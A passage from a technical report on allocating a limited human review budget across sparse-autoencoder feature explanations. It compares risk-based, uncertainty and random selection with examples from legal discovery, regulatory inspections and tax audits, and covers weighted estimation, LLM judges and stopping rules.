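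Except in Task C, random training did worst where relevant documents were rarest, because a random batch contains few of them to learn from. Ranking can also help less when targets are common. If a share θ of the items are targets, a perfect ranking finds at most 1/θ times as many per review as random selection. That is 400 times as many if 0.25% of items are targets, but only five times if 20% of explanations are defective. Cormack and Grossman expect reviewing the likeliest documents first to have a smaller advantage when at least 10% of documents are relevant, but they had no such collection to test.

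The likeliest-first strategy also needed a good set of starting documents. When the researchers replaced the initial keyword search with 1,000 random documents, the number of documents to read for task 203 rose from 6,000 to 637,000, most of the collection, because the random batch contained only two relevant documents. On the other seven tasks, a random start added at most 4,000 documents.

Uncertainty sampling nearly matched likeliest first, but only when training ended at the right time. On task A, ending training after 8,000 documents meant reviewing 12,000 in total, while ending it after 2,000 meant reviewing 210,000. Cormack and Grossman observed informally that uncertainty sampling trained the better classifier when training ended well before the review did. Likeliest first is therefore better for finding relevant documents quickly, while uncertainty sampling is better for training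 a classifier to judge documents that nobody will read.

Supporters of random training argue that a hand-picked starting set can make the classifier miss some kinds of document. Cormack and Grossman reply that a random one can too. In their example, a collection has 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each is relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails but only one relevant spreadsheet on average, and about 37% of such samples would include no relevant spreadsheets. The classifier might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

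The study could have missed some blind spots because, for the four tasks from real legal proceedings, it counted as relevant only documents that lawyers had already found and handed over. A method got no credit for finding relevant documents that the original review had overlooked, and no penalty for missing them.

### The test on discarded documents

Lawyers who stop reading have to show that they didn't leave too much behind. They can draw a random sample of the documents they haven't read, read those, and estimate two quantities:

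elusion = relevant documents missed / all documents not read

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + relevant documents missed)

According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because a sample of that size gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is much too wide for rare documents.

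Suppose lawyers have 700,000 documents, read 10,000 and find 1,500 relevant ones. They then sample 2,399 of the other 690,000 and find two that are relevant. Although the estimated elusion is only 0.08%, that amounts to about 575 missed documents, so the estimated recall is 1,500 / 2,075, or 72%. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 42% to 96%. Even if the sample had contained none, recall could be as low as about 63%.

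The test is also biased if lawyers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as it passes. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show this with a large collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half. Before the review, the lawyers pick ten documents at random. They stop when the review has reached five of the ten, which puts their estimate of recall at 50%. On average, they will really have found

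(1/2) · 10/11 ≈ 45%

The estimate jumps each time the review reaches one of the ten test documents, and the lawyers always stop right after a jump. With 100 test documents instead of ten, the average is 49.5%. Lewis and colleagues' simplest correction has the lawyers wait for at most one more test document. They also found that larger test samples usually reduced the total cost, because small ones often made lawyers read far more than they needed to. Courts have also penalized parties for missing the recall they had promised.

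For features, elusion is more useful than recall. A team that reviews 1,000 of a million explanations can't find most of the defects, so its recall will be close to zero however it chooses what to review. In the earlier example, where selection by uncertainty found 350 of 200,000 defects, recall was under 0.2%. Elusion was 20%, which is how often the unchecked explanations will mislead people. The team could estimate elusion to within about 8 percentage points by reviewing 100 random features from the rest.

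### Workplace inspections in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a program that chose some of these inspections at random. Each year, OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates in its survey and about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, software randomly chose which ones the office would visit.

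The researchers compared workplaces that the software had chosen with those it had not. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by choosing the same number of workplaces in other ways. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Workplaces that OSHA would inspect | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual program |
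|---|---|
| Highest average injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Highest injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest effect of an inspection, predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times as many |

The baseline was a random choice among workplaces on the two lists, which already had high injury rates. Johnson and colleagues report in their appendix that workplaces averaged 12.8 injuries serious enough to affect a person's work per 100 full-time workers on one list and 7.0 on the other. The average for all private workplaces was 2.3. The advantage over a random choice among all workplaces would probably be larger.

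A simple average over four years achieved three-quarters of the improvement. Several bad years are better evidence of a lasting problem than one, which can be bad luck. A feature team may likewise gain more from averaging scores over several draws than from building an elaborate predictor.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that the workplaces with the worst records aren't always those where an inspection does the most good. The distinction made little difference for inspections, perhaps because they prevented a similar share of injuries in many workplaces. It could matter more for features, because a reviewer may easily repair an explanation that is slightly too broad but be unable to repair one for a feature with no clear pattern.

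Targeting did best in this case because OSHA had past injury records it could use to predict later injuries. The predictions also remained useful in later years, since models trained on data from 2001 to 2006 gave similar benefits on the lists for 2007 to 2010. But measuring the benefit of targeting required the random inspections. If OSHA had visited only the most dangerous workplaces, the researchers would have had no similar uninspected workplaces to compare them with.

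### Pollution inspections in India

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an environmental regulator in India that normally chose which industrial plants to inspect. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra inspections at random. These plants improved their compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

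The regulator concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution by three times more than the same number of random inspections would. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how plants respond, but the experiment directly measured the weak effect of the extra inspections.

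The regulator did this well even though it had poor information about how much each plant polluted. A weak signal can be enough if a few plants cause much of the harm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plants produce half of all pollution, and the other 990 produce the rest in equal amounts. Fifty random inspections would cover 5% of the pollution on average. If a poor signal puts just 3 of the 10 worst plants among the 50, the inspections cover

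3 · 5% + 47 · (50% / 990) ≈ 17%

This is about three and a half times as much, although the regulator still misses seven of the ten worst plants. Ranking features by rough bands of harm could help a review team in the same way, but only if the bands predict real harm better than chance.

### Tax audits and the price of an unbiased estimate

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has two goals similar to those that compete for a feature team's budget. It wants to find unpaid tax, and it has to estimate how much goes unpaid in total. One program selects the riskiest tax returns for audit, and a separate one audits about 15,000 random returns a year. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both goals.

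The experiment used returns from the random audit program for 2006 to 2014, whose full audit results were already known. Each year, a selection method could choose up to 600 of more than 10,000 returns and receive their audit results. A model trained on these results predicted how much unpaid tax an audit of each new return would find. For the first two years, every method chose returns at random because the model had nothing to learn from.

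The table shows how much unpaid tax each method found over the whole period and how well it estimated the average amount per return. The bias is the average error over 20 repetitions on different subsets of the data, and the spread is the standard deviation of the error. The last column combines them as √(bias² + spread²), which is roughly the typical error in a single estimate.

| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Combined error |
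|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| Highest predicted amount plus a bonus for uncertainty | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 18% |
| Mostly highest predicted amount, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, groups returns by predicted unpaid tax and draws at random within each group, taking more from groups with higher predictions. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the method can give an unbiased estimate. It found $2.1 million less unpaid tax than always choosing the highest predictions, a difference of about 5% that was within the study's margin of error. It found more than three times as much as random selection.

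An unbiased estimate therefore cost little revenue, but it was less precise. Its spread was twice that of a fully random sample, and a single estimate would typically be further from the truth than the biased one from the highest predictions. (With a different setting of the method, the spread fell to 24.5% and the audits found $1 million less.) The IRS may still have good reason to prefer the unbiased method, because random errors tend to cancel over several years, while a bias can recur every year and the agency can't tell how large it is without random audits. Henderson and colleagues say that estimates without a guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public agencies.

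Adding a bonus for uncertainty didn't increase revenue but led to more audits of people with high incomes, whose results were hard to predict. The method couldn't distinguish a lack of data, which more audits would fix, from results that vary a lot. Selecting explanations for review by uncertainty has the same problem with those that reviewers will always disagree about.

Choosing the returns with the highest predictions worked best because the model had good data to learn from. It started with 1,200 random audits, more than the feature team's whole budget, and could use 500 pieces of information about each return. This strategy may also have worked unusually well because the returns changed each year and the model's mistakes sometimes resulted in exploration. The feature dictionary doesn't change between rounds, and the team can review only 0.1% of it, compared with about 6% of the returns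 in each year of this study. Henderson and colleagues warn that a larger population may need more deliberate exploration.

### Which conditions hold for features

Risk-based selection worked best in all four fields when the goal was to find or prevent the most harm. The table lists the conditions that led to these results and the conditions that favor the other strategies.

| Condition | Strategy it favors | Does it hold for features? |
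|---|---|---|
| A few items cause much of the harm | Risk | Probably, for features in monitors and filters |
| Targets are rare | Risk | Yes for dangerous features, less so for ordinary defects |
| A score predicts the outcome | Risk | Partly for defects, unknown for harm |
| Many past verdicts are available | Risk or uncertainty | Not for a first dictionary |
| A predictor will judge the items that nobody reviews | Uncertainty | Only if the team trains one |
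| Someone needs the overall rate | Random | Yes, if people will rely on unreviewed explanations |

The feature team's lack of past verdicts is a serious handicap. The lawyers' classifier learned from thousands of documents, and even one of its batches was as large as the team's entire budget. Published human checks of explanations are much smaller, and in *SAEExplainer* each annotator judged 50 features. The team can work in smaller batches, though. When Cormack and Grossman reran likeliest first with batches of 100 documents instead of 1,000, it did slightly better.

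Verdicts on explanations are also less certain than an audit result in dollars, but this may matter less than it seems, because a classifier can apparently learn from many wrong verdicts if they still point it toward the right kind of document. On task A, only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked as relevant met the final standard, yet likeliest first reached its goal with 11,000 documents, compared with 85,000 for random training. However, the simulated reviewer always gave a document the same verdict, while real reviewers of explanations may change their minds.

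The biggest difference is that harm from a wrong explanation is hard to observe. OSHA's data are imperfect, since employers report injuries themselves and an inspection may change what they report, but they still gave the researchers an outcome to predict. If a monitor lets a dangerous conversation through because someone misunderstood a feature, people may never notice. The team then can't find out that a feature it rated at 1,000 for harm should have been rated 10. Because harm varies much more than the chance of a defect, the risk ranking depends mostly on the harm rating, which is the number the team is least able to check.

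The team can check part of that number by running its monitor on transcripts whose correct classification it knows and counting how many the monitor gets wrong. This count measures how many decisions fail, but not how much damage each failure would do in real use.

Random selection has one advantage in inspections that mostly disappears for features. Conversable Economist suggests keeping a random element in OSHA's choices because employers who can't predict a visit have more reason to stay careful. With features, only the people who produce the explanations could change their behavior to avoid review.

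### Replaying the strategies on a random sample

The studies of legal documents and tax returns compared strategies by replaying them on cases with known answers. A team that has reviewed 1,000 random features can do the same without further human work. It hides the verdicts, uses each strategy to choose 200 of the 1,000 features, and counts the defects in each selection.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this design for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The study ranks the probe's cases by their risk of error and removes the riskiest 20%, as if people had reviewed them. It then compares the error rate in the remaining cases with the average from 100 random rankings.

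Suppose that 200 of the team's 1,000 features have defective explanations. A random sample of 200 features would usually include between 30 and 50 of the defects. If the 200 features with the highest estimated chance of a defect include 90, the score is clearly useful, and about 14% of the other 800 features have defects, compared with about 20% after random selection. Finding only 42 would show no clear advantage over chance.

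To evaluate selection by uncertainty, the team should compare trained predictors instead of counting defects. It can use the strategy to select from 500 of the features, train a predictor on the selection, and test it on the other 500. The team also has to leave out of the replay any verdicts it used to train its risk score, or the score will look better than it is.

The replay can compare strategies only for defects common enough to appear in the sample, so it can't show which strategy is best at finding rare, dangerous ones.

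## Combining the strategies in one budget

A team can split its 1,000 reviews among the strategies. It can review many of the high-risk features, fewer of the doubtful ones and a small share of the rest, and still estimate how many explanations in the whole dictionary are defective. This works if every feature has some chance of review and the team records that chance.

### The procedure

1. The pipeline scores every feature, and a judge model gives each explanation an automatic verdict, "sound" or "defective". If the judge reads 20 passages per feature, as the reviewers do, this costs about $1,200 for the whole dictionary.
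2. The team sorts the features into strata, such as high-risk, uncertain and other. A feature that is both risky and uncertain goes into the high-risk stratum, so that each feature belongs to exactly one.
3. The team gives every feature a non-zero inclusion probability.
4. Reviewers start with a pilot of 50 random features from each stratum.
5. The team uses the pilot's defect rates to divide the other 850 reviews among the strata.
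6. People review the selected features in shuffled order, without knowing which stratum each comes from.
7. The team weights each verdict by the number of features it represents.
8. The team repairs the defective explanations and, where it can, the cause of the defects.
9. Reviewers check a new random sample to find out whether the repairs worked.

The strata have to stay fixed once the pilot begins. If the team moves a feature to another stratum because of its pilot verdict, the inclusion probabilities no longer match how the team chose the sample. The pilot verdicts count toward the 1,000 reviews, but using them to set the size of the final sample introduces a slight bias. The team can avoid this by fixing the pilot's weight in the final average in advance.

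### A worked case

In this hypothetical case, the 2,000 high-risk features are those that a monitor or filter uses, or that tests have linked to bad behavior. The 98,000 uncertain features have low, unstable or conflicting scores. The team reviews 400 high-risk features, 300 uncertain ones and 300 of the other 900,000.

| Stratum | Features | Reviews | Features per review | Defects found | Estimated defects |
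|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 120 (30%) | 600 |
| Uncertain | 98,000 | 300 | 327 | 105 (35%) | 34,300 |
| Other | 900,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 30 (10%) | 90,000 |
| **All** | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | | 255 | **124,900** |

The estimated defect rate is 12.5%. The calculation is an example of inverse-probability weighting:

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ D_i / π_i, summed over the reviewed features

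Here π_i is the inclusion probability of feature i, which is 400/2,000 = 0.2 for a high-risk feature. A high-risk feature with a defective explanation adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the sum if the program selects it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds 0.2 · 5 = 1, the same as in a full count. This holds for any other probability above zero.

To calculate the margin of error, let W_h be stratum h's share of the dictionary, θ_h its defect rate and n_h its number of reviews. The variance of the estimate is approximately

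Σ W_h² · θ_h(1 − θ_h) / n_h

which gives a 95% interval of 12.5% plus or minus 3.1 points. About 97% of the variance comes from the stratum of other features, where 300 reviews have to represent 900,000 features.

Without weights, the team would report a defect rate of 25.5% (255 defects in 1,000 reviews), twice the correct estimate. The usual formula would give a margin of error of only 2.7 points, so the unweighted figure would also look more precise than the correct one. The correction for reviewers' mistakes also has to start from the weighted share of flagged explanations.

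The 100 features in the safety monitor, all of which the team should review, can form their own stratum. The other 300 high-risk reviews then go to the remaining 1,900 high-risk features. Each verdict on a monitor feature would count once, and each verdict on another high-risk feature would count 6.3 times (1,900/300).

### Estimating and finding

The 400, 300 and 300 reviews are a compromise. A team that only wanted the most precise overall estimate would follow a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

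n_h = n · N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k, with σ_h = √(θ_h(1 − θ_h))

where N_h is the number of features in stratum h and the sum covers all strata. Large strata get more reviews, and so do strata whose verdicts vary more. For the three strata, N_h σ_h is about 917, 46,700 and 270,000, so the rule assigns 3, 147 and 850 reviews. The table compares this allocation with others.

| Allocation | High-risk | Uncertain | Other | Margin of error | High-risk defects found | All defects found |
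|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (on average) | 2 | 98 | 900 | ± 2.0 points | 0.6 | 125 |
| Neyman's rule | 3 | 147 | 850 | ± 2.0 points | 0.9 | 137 |
| The worked case | 400 | 300 | 300 | ± 3.1 points | 120 | 255 |
| More reviews of other features | 400 | 100 | 500 | ± 2.5 points | 120 | 205 |
| High-risk only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No estimate | 300 | 300 |

Estimating the overall defect rate and finding high-risk defects require different allocations because the high-risk stratum makes up only 0.2% of the dictionary. Even if all 2,000 explanations in it were defective, the overall defect rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Neyman's rule therefore allocates almost no reviews to the features that matter most for safety. It also hardly improves on a simple random sample here, since most of such a sample already comes from the largest stratum.

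The fourth row is probably a better compromise than the worked case. It moves 200 reviews from uncertain to other features, which narrows the interval without losing any high-risk defects. However, it finds 50 fewer defects overall and widens the margin of error for the uncertain stratum from plus or minus 5 points to plus or minus 9. A team that also wants to train a predictor of human verdicts may prefer to keep all 300 reviews of uncertain features. A simple way to plan is to decide how many high-risk reviews the team needs, then divide the rest by Neyman's rule and adjust for any other goal.

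The allocation doesn't require accurate defect rates. If the pilot found 14, 18 and 6 defects in its three groups of 50, the rule would assign 3, 138 and 859 reviews, which is close to the ideal. Finding no defects in a stratum is a bigger problem, because the rule then assigns that stratum no further reviews. This would happen about 36% of the time in a stratum with a 2% defect rate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a constant to the estimated spread of every stratum.

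### Adding the automatic verdicts

So far the estimate uses human verdicts only for the features that people reviewed, and ignores what the judge model found in the others. Prediction-powered inference uses both. Let A_i be 1 if the judge calls explanation i defective and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ A_i + (1/N) · Σ (D_i − A_i) / π_i

The first sum covers all features. The second covers only the reviewed ones and corrects the judge's average by the weighted difference between the human scores and the judge's scores.

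Suppose the judge flags 40% of the high-risk explanations, 50% of the uncertain ones and 5% of the others, both in the whole strata and among the reviewed features. That is 9.5% of the dictionary. In the three strata, people's defect rates differ from the judge's by −10, −15 and +5 points, so the correction is

0.002 · (−10) + 0.098 · (−15) + 0.9 · 5 = +3.0 points

and the estimate is again 12.5%. The judge's own figure was too low because it missed half of the defects in the largest stratum. If the team averaged the differences without weights, it would get a correction of −7 points and an estimate of 2.5%.

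The correction keeps the estimate right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can widen the interval. The team can guard against this by giving the automatic verdicts a weight w between 0 and 1. For a simple random sample of n features, the variance is then

(σ_D² − 2wρσ_D σ_A + w²σ_A²) / n

where σ_D and σ_A are the standard deviations of the human and automatic verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest at w = ρσ_D/σ_A. Substituting this value gives

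(1 − ρ²) · σ_D² / n

so the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 minus the squared correlation. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, derive the same factor for unequal sampling and discuss fixed weights of 1 and ½. The table shows how these change the variance when σ_D and σ_A are equal.

| Correlation | Variance at w = 1 | Variance at w = ½ | Variance at best w | Margin at best w, instead of ± 2.0 | Equivalent random reviews |
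|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 times | 0.95 times | 0.91 times | ± 2.0 points | 1,100 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 times | 0.55 times | 0.51 times | ± 1.5 points | 1,960 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the automatic verdicts are worth about 100 extra reviews, and at 0.7, nearly a thousand. If 12.5% of explanations are defective, a judge that catches half of the defects and wrongly flags 15% of sound explanations has a correlation of about 0.3. A judge that catches 70% of the defects and wrongly flags 3% of sound explanations has a correlation of about 0.7.

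In the worked case, the margin of 3.1 points would shrink to 3.0 or 2.2 if the correlation held within each stratum. The correlation will usually be lower there, because the strata already capture much of the information in the scores. The correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 between scores and people's average ratings are therefore an optimistic guide.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a gain between these two cases in a test on search results. With 30 human labels, its method cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Using 60,000 machine labels was hardly better than using 3,000, which is 100 for each human label. At that ratio, the feature team needs automatic verdicts on only 100,000 features, which would cost about $120.

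If the team trains the judge on human reviews, it has to use different reviews to correct the judge's errors. The judge will agree more with reviews it was trained on than with new ones, so reusing them would make the correction too small. The team can train on one half of the reviews and correct with the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

### A separate chance for each feature

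Active statistical inference sets an inclusion probability for each feature, rather than one for a whole stratum of thousands. Zrnic and Candès (*Active Statistical Inference*, 2024) show that the ideal probability is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on an item. Because that size isn't known in advance, they use the model's uncertainty instead, and mix in some uniform random sampling so that every item has a reasonable chance of being selected.

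They compared the method with plain random sampling, which uses no predictions, and with prediction-powered inference on a random sample. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a survey, the method needed over 85% fewer responses than plain random sampling, but only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference, so most of the saving came from the predictions and a smaller part from choosing whom to ask. On census and protein data, the method needed around 75 to 80% fewer labels than plain random sampling, and from 20% to over 60% fewer than prediction-powered inference.

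Choosing by uncertainty could also do worse than choosing at random when the model was trained on just ten survey responses, until the researchers began retraining it on new ones. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found a similar problem when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for human labeling. The model was often overconfident, so some texts it had got wrong had a very small chance of selection and a very large weight if selected.

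The overconfident predictor from the section on uncertainty shows how this would affect the feature team. It gave each of 700,000 high-scoring explanations a 2% chance of a defect, but 10% of them were defective. The table gives the margin of error for the dictionary's 20% defect rate when the team combines 1,000 reviews with its predictions at full weight.

| Chance of review | Margin of error |
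|---|---|
| The same for every feature | ± 2.6 points |
| Proportional to the predictor's uncertainty | ± 4.5 points |
| Half of each | ± 2.8 points |
| Proportional to the typical size of its real errors | ± 2.5 points |

In the second row, each reviewed feature from the high-scoring group stands for 5,350 others, so a few unexpected defects can change the estimate a lot. The potential benefit is small, because even perfect knowledge of where the predictor fails would narrow the margin by only about 0.1 points compared with giving every feature an equal chance of review.

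Li and colleagues first label a random batch, use it to estimate where the model makes errors, and then choose a mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling. When the uncertainty scores are poor, the mixture moves toward uniform sampling. In their experiments, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone. The pilot can serve as the random batch, though its 150 verdicts may be too few to find a good mixture.

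A judge's uncertainty may be only weakly related to its errors. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined a dataset in which the correlation between the two was 0.16. Targeting the uncertain cases there could have reduced the variance by at most about 1.5%.

### Savings and failures in active testing

Active testing applies the same idea to measuring a model's performance when people can label only part of a test set. Feature review is a similar task, with explanations in place of the model's answers.

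Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, had a second language model pick texts on which the tested model was likely to do badly. This typically lowered the error in the estimated performance by 25 to 50% compared with random selection. The method failed when a large Llama model selected movie-review texts to test itself. Among the 45 texts on which the model's answers differed most from the labels, 75% of the labels were wrong. The method worked after the researchers removed the texts with the most surprising labels.

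A feature team should expect the same problem with its own verdicts. In the worked case, one wrong verdict on a feature from the largest stratum changes the estimated number of defects by 3,000, or 0.3 percentage points. Second readings are most valuable in that stratum, for approved explanations as well as flagged ones.

Liu and colleagues first gave each exam-style question its own probability of being labeled, with matching weights, but this did no better than random selection. They then sorted the questions into five strata by how much a smaller model's answers varied in meaning, and divided the labels among the strata using an approximation of Neyman's rule. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% and saved an average of 22.9% of the labels. The strata did better because a single misjudged question could no longer get an extreme weight.

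In *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026), the best selection rule reduced the estimation error by about 40% across three sets of medical and science questions. But seven of the nine rules did worse than random selection overall, and choosing by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error. The successful rules did not assume that confident answers were correct.

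For a first dictionary, strata combined with prediction-powered inference are the safer choice. Individual probabilities become more attractive once the team has several thousand verdicts and can measure where its judge goes wrong.

### AI agents as a middle tier

The team can use AI agents as a step between a cheap judge and a human reviewer. An agent can run experiments on a feature, such as searching for near misses, writing new test passages and amplifying the feature to see its effects. The agent in *From Input to Output* used about 26 cents' worth of tokens per feature, while a judge's verdict costs about 0.12 cents and a human review costs $3.50.

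Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to buy an expensive verdict in addition to a cheap one when the goal is a precise average. Let c_g be the price of the cheap verdict, c_h the price of the human one, v the variance of human verdicts and m the mean squared difference between the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, m is simply the share on which they disagree. The best share of cheap verdicts to check is

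√( (c_g / c_h) · m / (v − m) )

People should check everything if m is at least v · c_h/(c_h + c_g), or if the formula gives more than 1. With a 12.5% defect rate, v is 0.125 · 0.875 = 0.109. A judge that disagrees with people on more than about 11% of explanations therefore doesn't help at full weight. The table shows the rule applied to three hypothetical machine reviewers.

| Machine reviewer | Price | Disagrees with people | Human checks | Cost of the same precision, compared with people alone |
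|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge: catches 50% of defects, wrongly flags 15% of sound explanations | $0.0012 | 19% | All | 100% |
| Strong judge: catches 70%, wrongly flags 3% | $0.0012 | 6.4% | 1 in 46 | 60% |
| Agent: catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | $0.26 | 4.3% | 1 in 5 | 70% |

The strong judge makes more mistakes than the agent but saves more, because it costs less than a hundredth as much. Agents are more useful for deciding what to do with individual features, where a human verdict is worth paying for only if it could change the decision.

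Let L be the loss if people keep relying on a defective explanation, and K the cost of withdrawing or rewriting a sound one. Without a review, the team would choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. A correct human verdict therefore saves, on average,

min( p · L, (1 − p) · K )

where p is the current chance of a defect. Suppose L is $200 and K is $20. At a price of $3.50, a review is worth buying if p lies between 1.75% and 82.5%. Below that range the team can keep the explanation, and above it the team can rewrite it, without asking anyone.

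Agents help by moving features out of this range. In the high-risk stratum, where 30% of explanations are defective, all 2,000 features start inside the range. The agents examine them for $520 and flag 508, of which 480 have defective explanations. Each flagged feature therefore has about a 94% chance of a defect, so the team no longer needs to review them individually, which saves about $1,780. The other 1,492 each have an 8% chance of a defect, so they remain worth reviewing. The team should still review a random sample of the flagged features to measure how often the agents are right and to keep every inclusion probability above zero.

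More machine reviewers don't necessarily bring much more evidence. If the errors of k judges all have the same correlation γ with one another, the judges are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)γ)

independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as a typical range for the correlation between different language models. At 0.4, three judges count as 1.7 and ten as 2.2, and no number of them can count as more than 2.5. Agents that see only activating passages will also share the judge's tendency to approve explanations that are too broad. Giving them different evidence, such as near misses and effects, is likely to help more than adding a fourth or fifth model.

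### When to stop

The team should write down its stopping rule before the first review. The right rule depends on the goal.

When the goal is an estimate, the team can stop reviewing once it reaches a planned margin of error. In the worked case, reducing the margin from 3.1 points to 2.0 would require people to review about 450 more features from the largest stratum, at a cost of about $1,600. That cost is justified only if a decision depends on the extra precision.

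Berrada and colleagues estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted results already collected. Their estimates were unreliable at first but generally good after about 100 labels, so a small estimated margin before then is not enough reason to stop labeling.

For a decision about whether the dictionary is good enough, the team compares the upper end of a one-sided interval with its tolerable rate. In the worked case, the 95% upper limit is

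12.5% + 1.645 · 1.58% = 15.1%

so the dictionary would narrowly fail if the team tolerated 15% and easily pass if it tolerated 20%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes tests of this kind that combine human and automatic verdicts. As in document review, stopping at the first favorable check makes the result look too good. A simple protection is to plan five checks and allow each a 1% chance of a wrong pass instead of 5%. The multiplier of 1.645 then becomes 2.33, and the total risk stays at or below 5%.

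When looking for defects, the team can stop once no remaining feature's review is expected to save more than it costs. After the planned sample, it may want to review the riskiest features left in the stratum. Those extra verdicts are useful for repair but don't belong in the weighted estimate.

The team should stop reviewing if second readers start to disagree with first readers, or if reviewers miss most of the planted defects. In either case, more reviews would only add unreliable verdicts, so the team has to fix the instructions before continuing.

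### Repair and a new audit

Correcting the 255 explanations in the worked case lowers the dictionary's defect rate from 12.49% to 12.46%. In the high-risk stratum the rate falls from 30% to 24%, which may justify the work, but the rest of the dictionary hardly changes. To make larger improvements, the team has to find out why the explanations fail.

Suppose most defects in the uncertain stratum are explanations that are too broad. The team adds near misses to the explainer's instructions and has it rewrite all 98,000 explanations. At the earlier prices, writing and scoring them costs about $1,260, the same as 360 human reviews. If the defect rate in the stratum falls from 35% to 20%, the rate for the whole dictionary falls from 12.5% to 11.0%.

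The old verdicts apply only to the old explanations, and the team may have adjusted the instructions to suit the 300 features it reviewed, so it needs to review a new random sample from the stratum to measure the improvement. With 100 new features, a real fall from 35% to 20% would be statistically significant more than 80% of the time. The team has to reserve these 100 reviews in the original budget or find another $350. If it changes the instructions for the whole dictionary, it should also sample the other strata, where the new instructions could make sound explanations worse.

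### Verdicts after retraining

A team may train a new sparse autoencoder on the same language model, for example to get a larger dictionary. Feature 6159 in the old dictionary is then unrelated to feature 6159 in the new one. The old feature may have a counterpart under another number, or it may have none.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity between paired directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

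By this definition, only 42% of the features were shared for Pythia-160M, a small model with about 32,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. A high detection score didn't guarantee that a feature had a counterpart in the other dictionary. One feature, explained as "abbreviated country name" in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865, but the feature paired with it responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

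A new dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations as well as the old one without containing the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although both SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that old verdicts still apply.

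Features that matter more to the model are more likely to reappear across SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The stable features carried most of the information that the model used for its predictions. Unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because these dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and larger dictionaries tend to share fewer of their features.

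Changes to training can make features more stable. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights, and the share of active features that recurred in three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But roughly 90% of the features stopped working.

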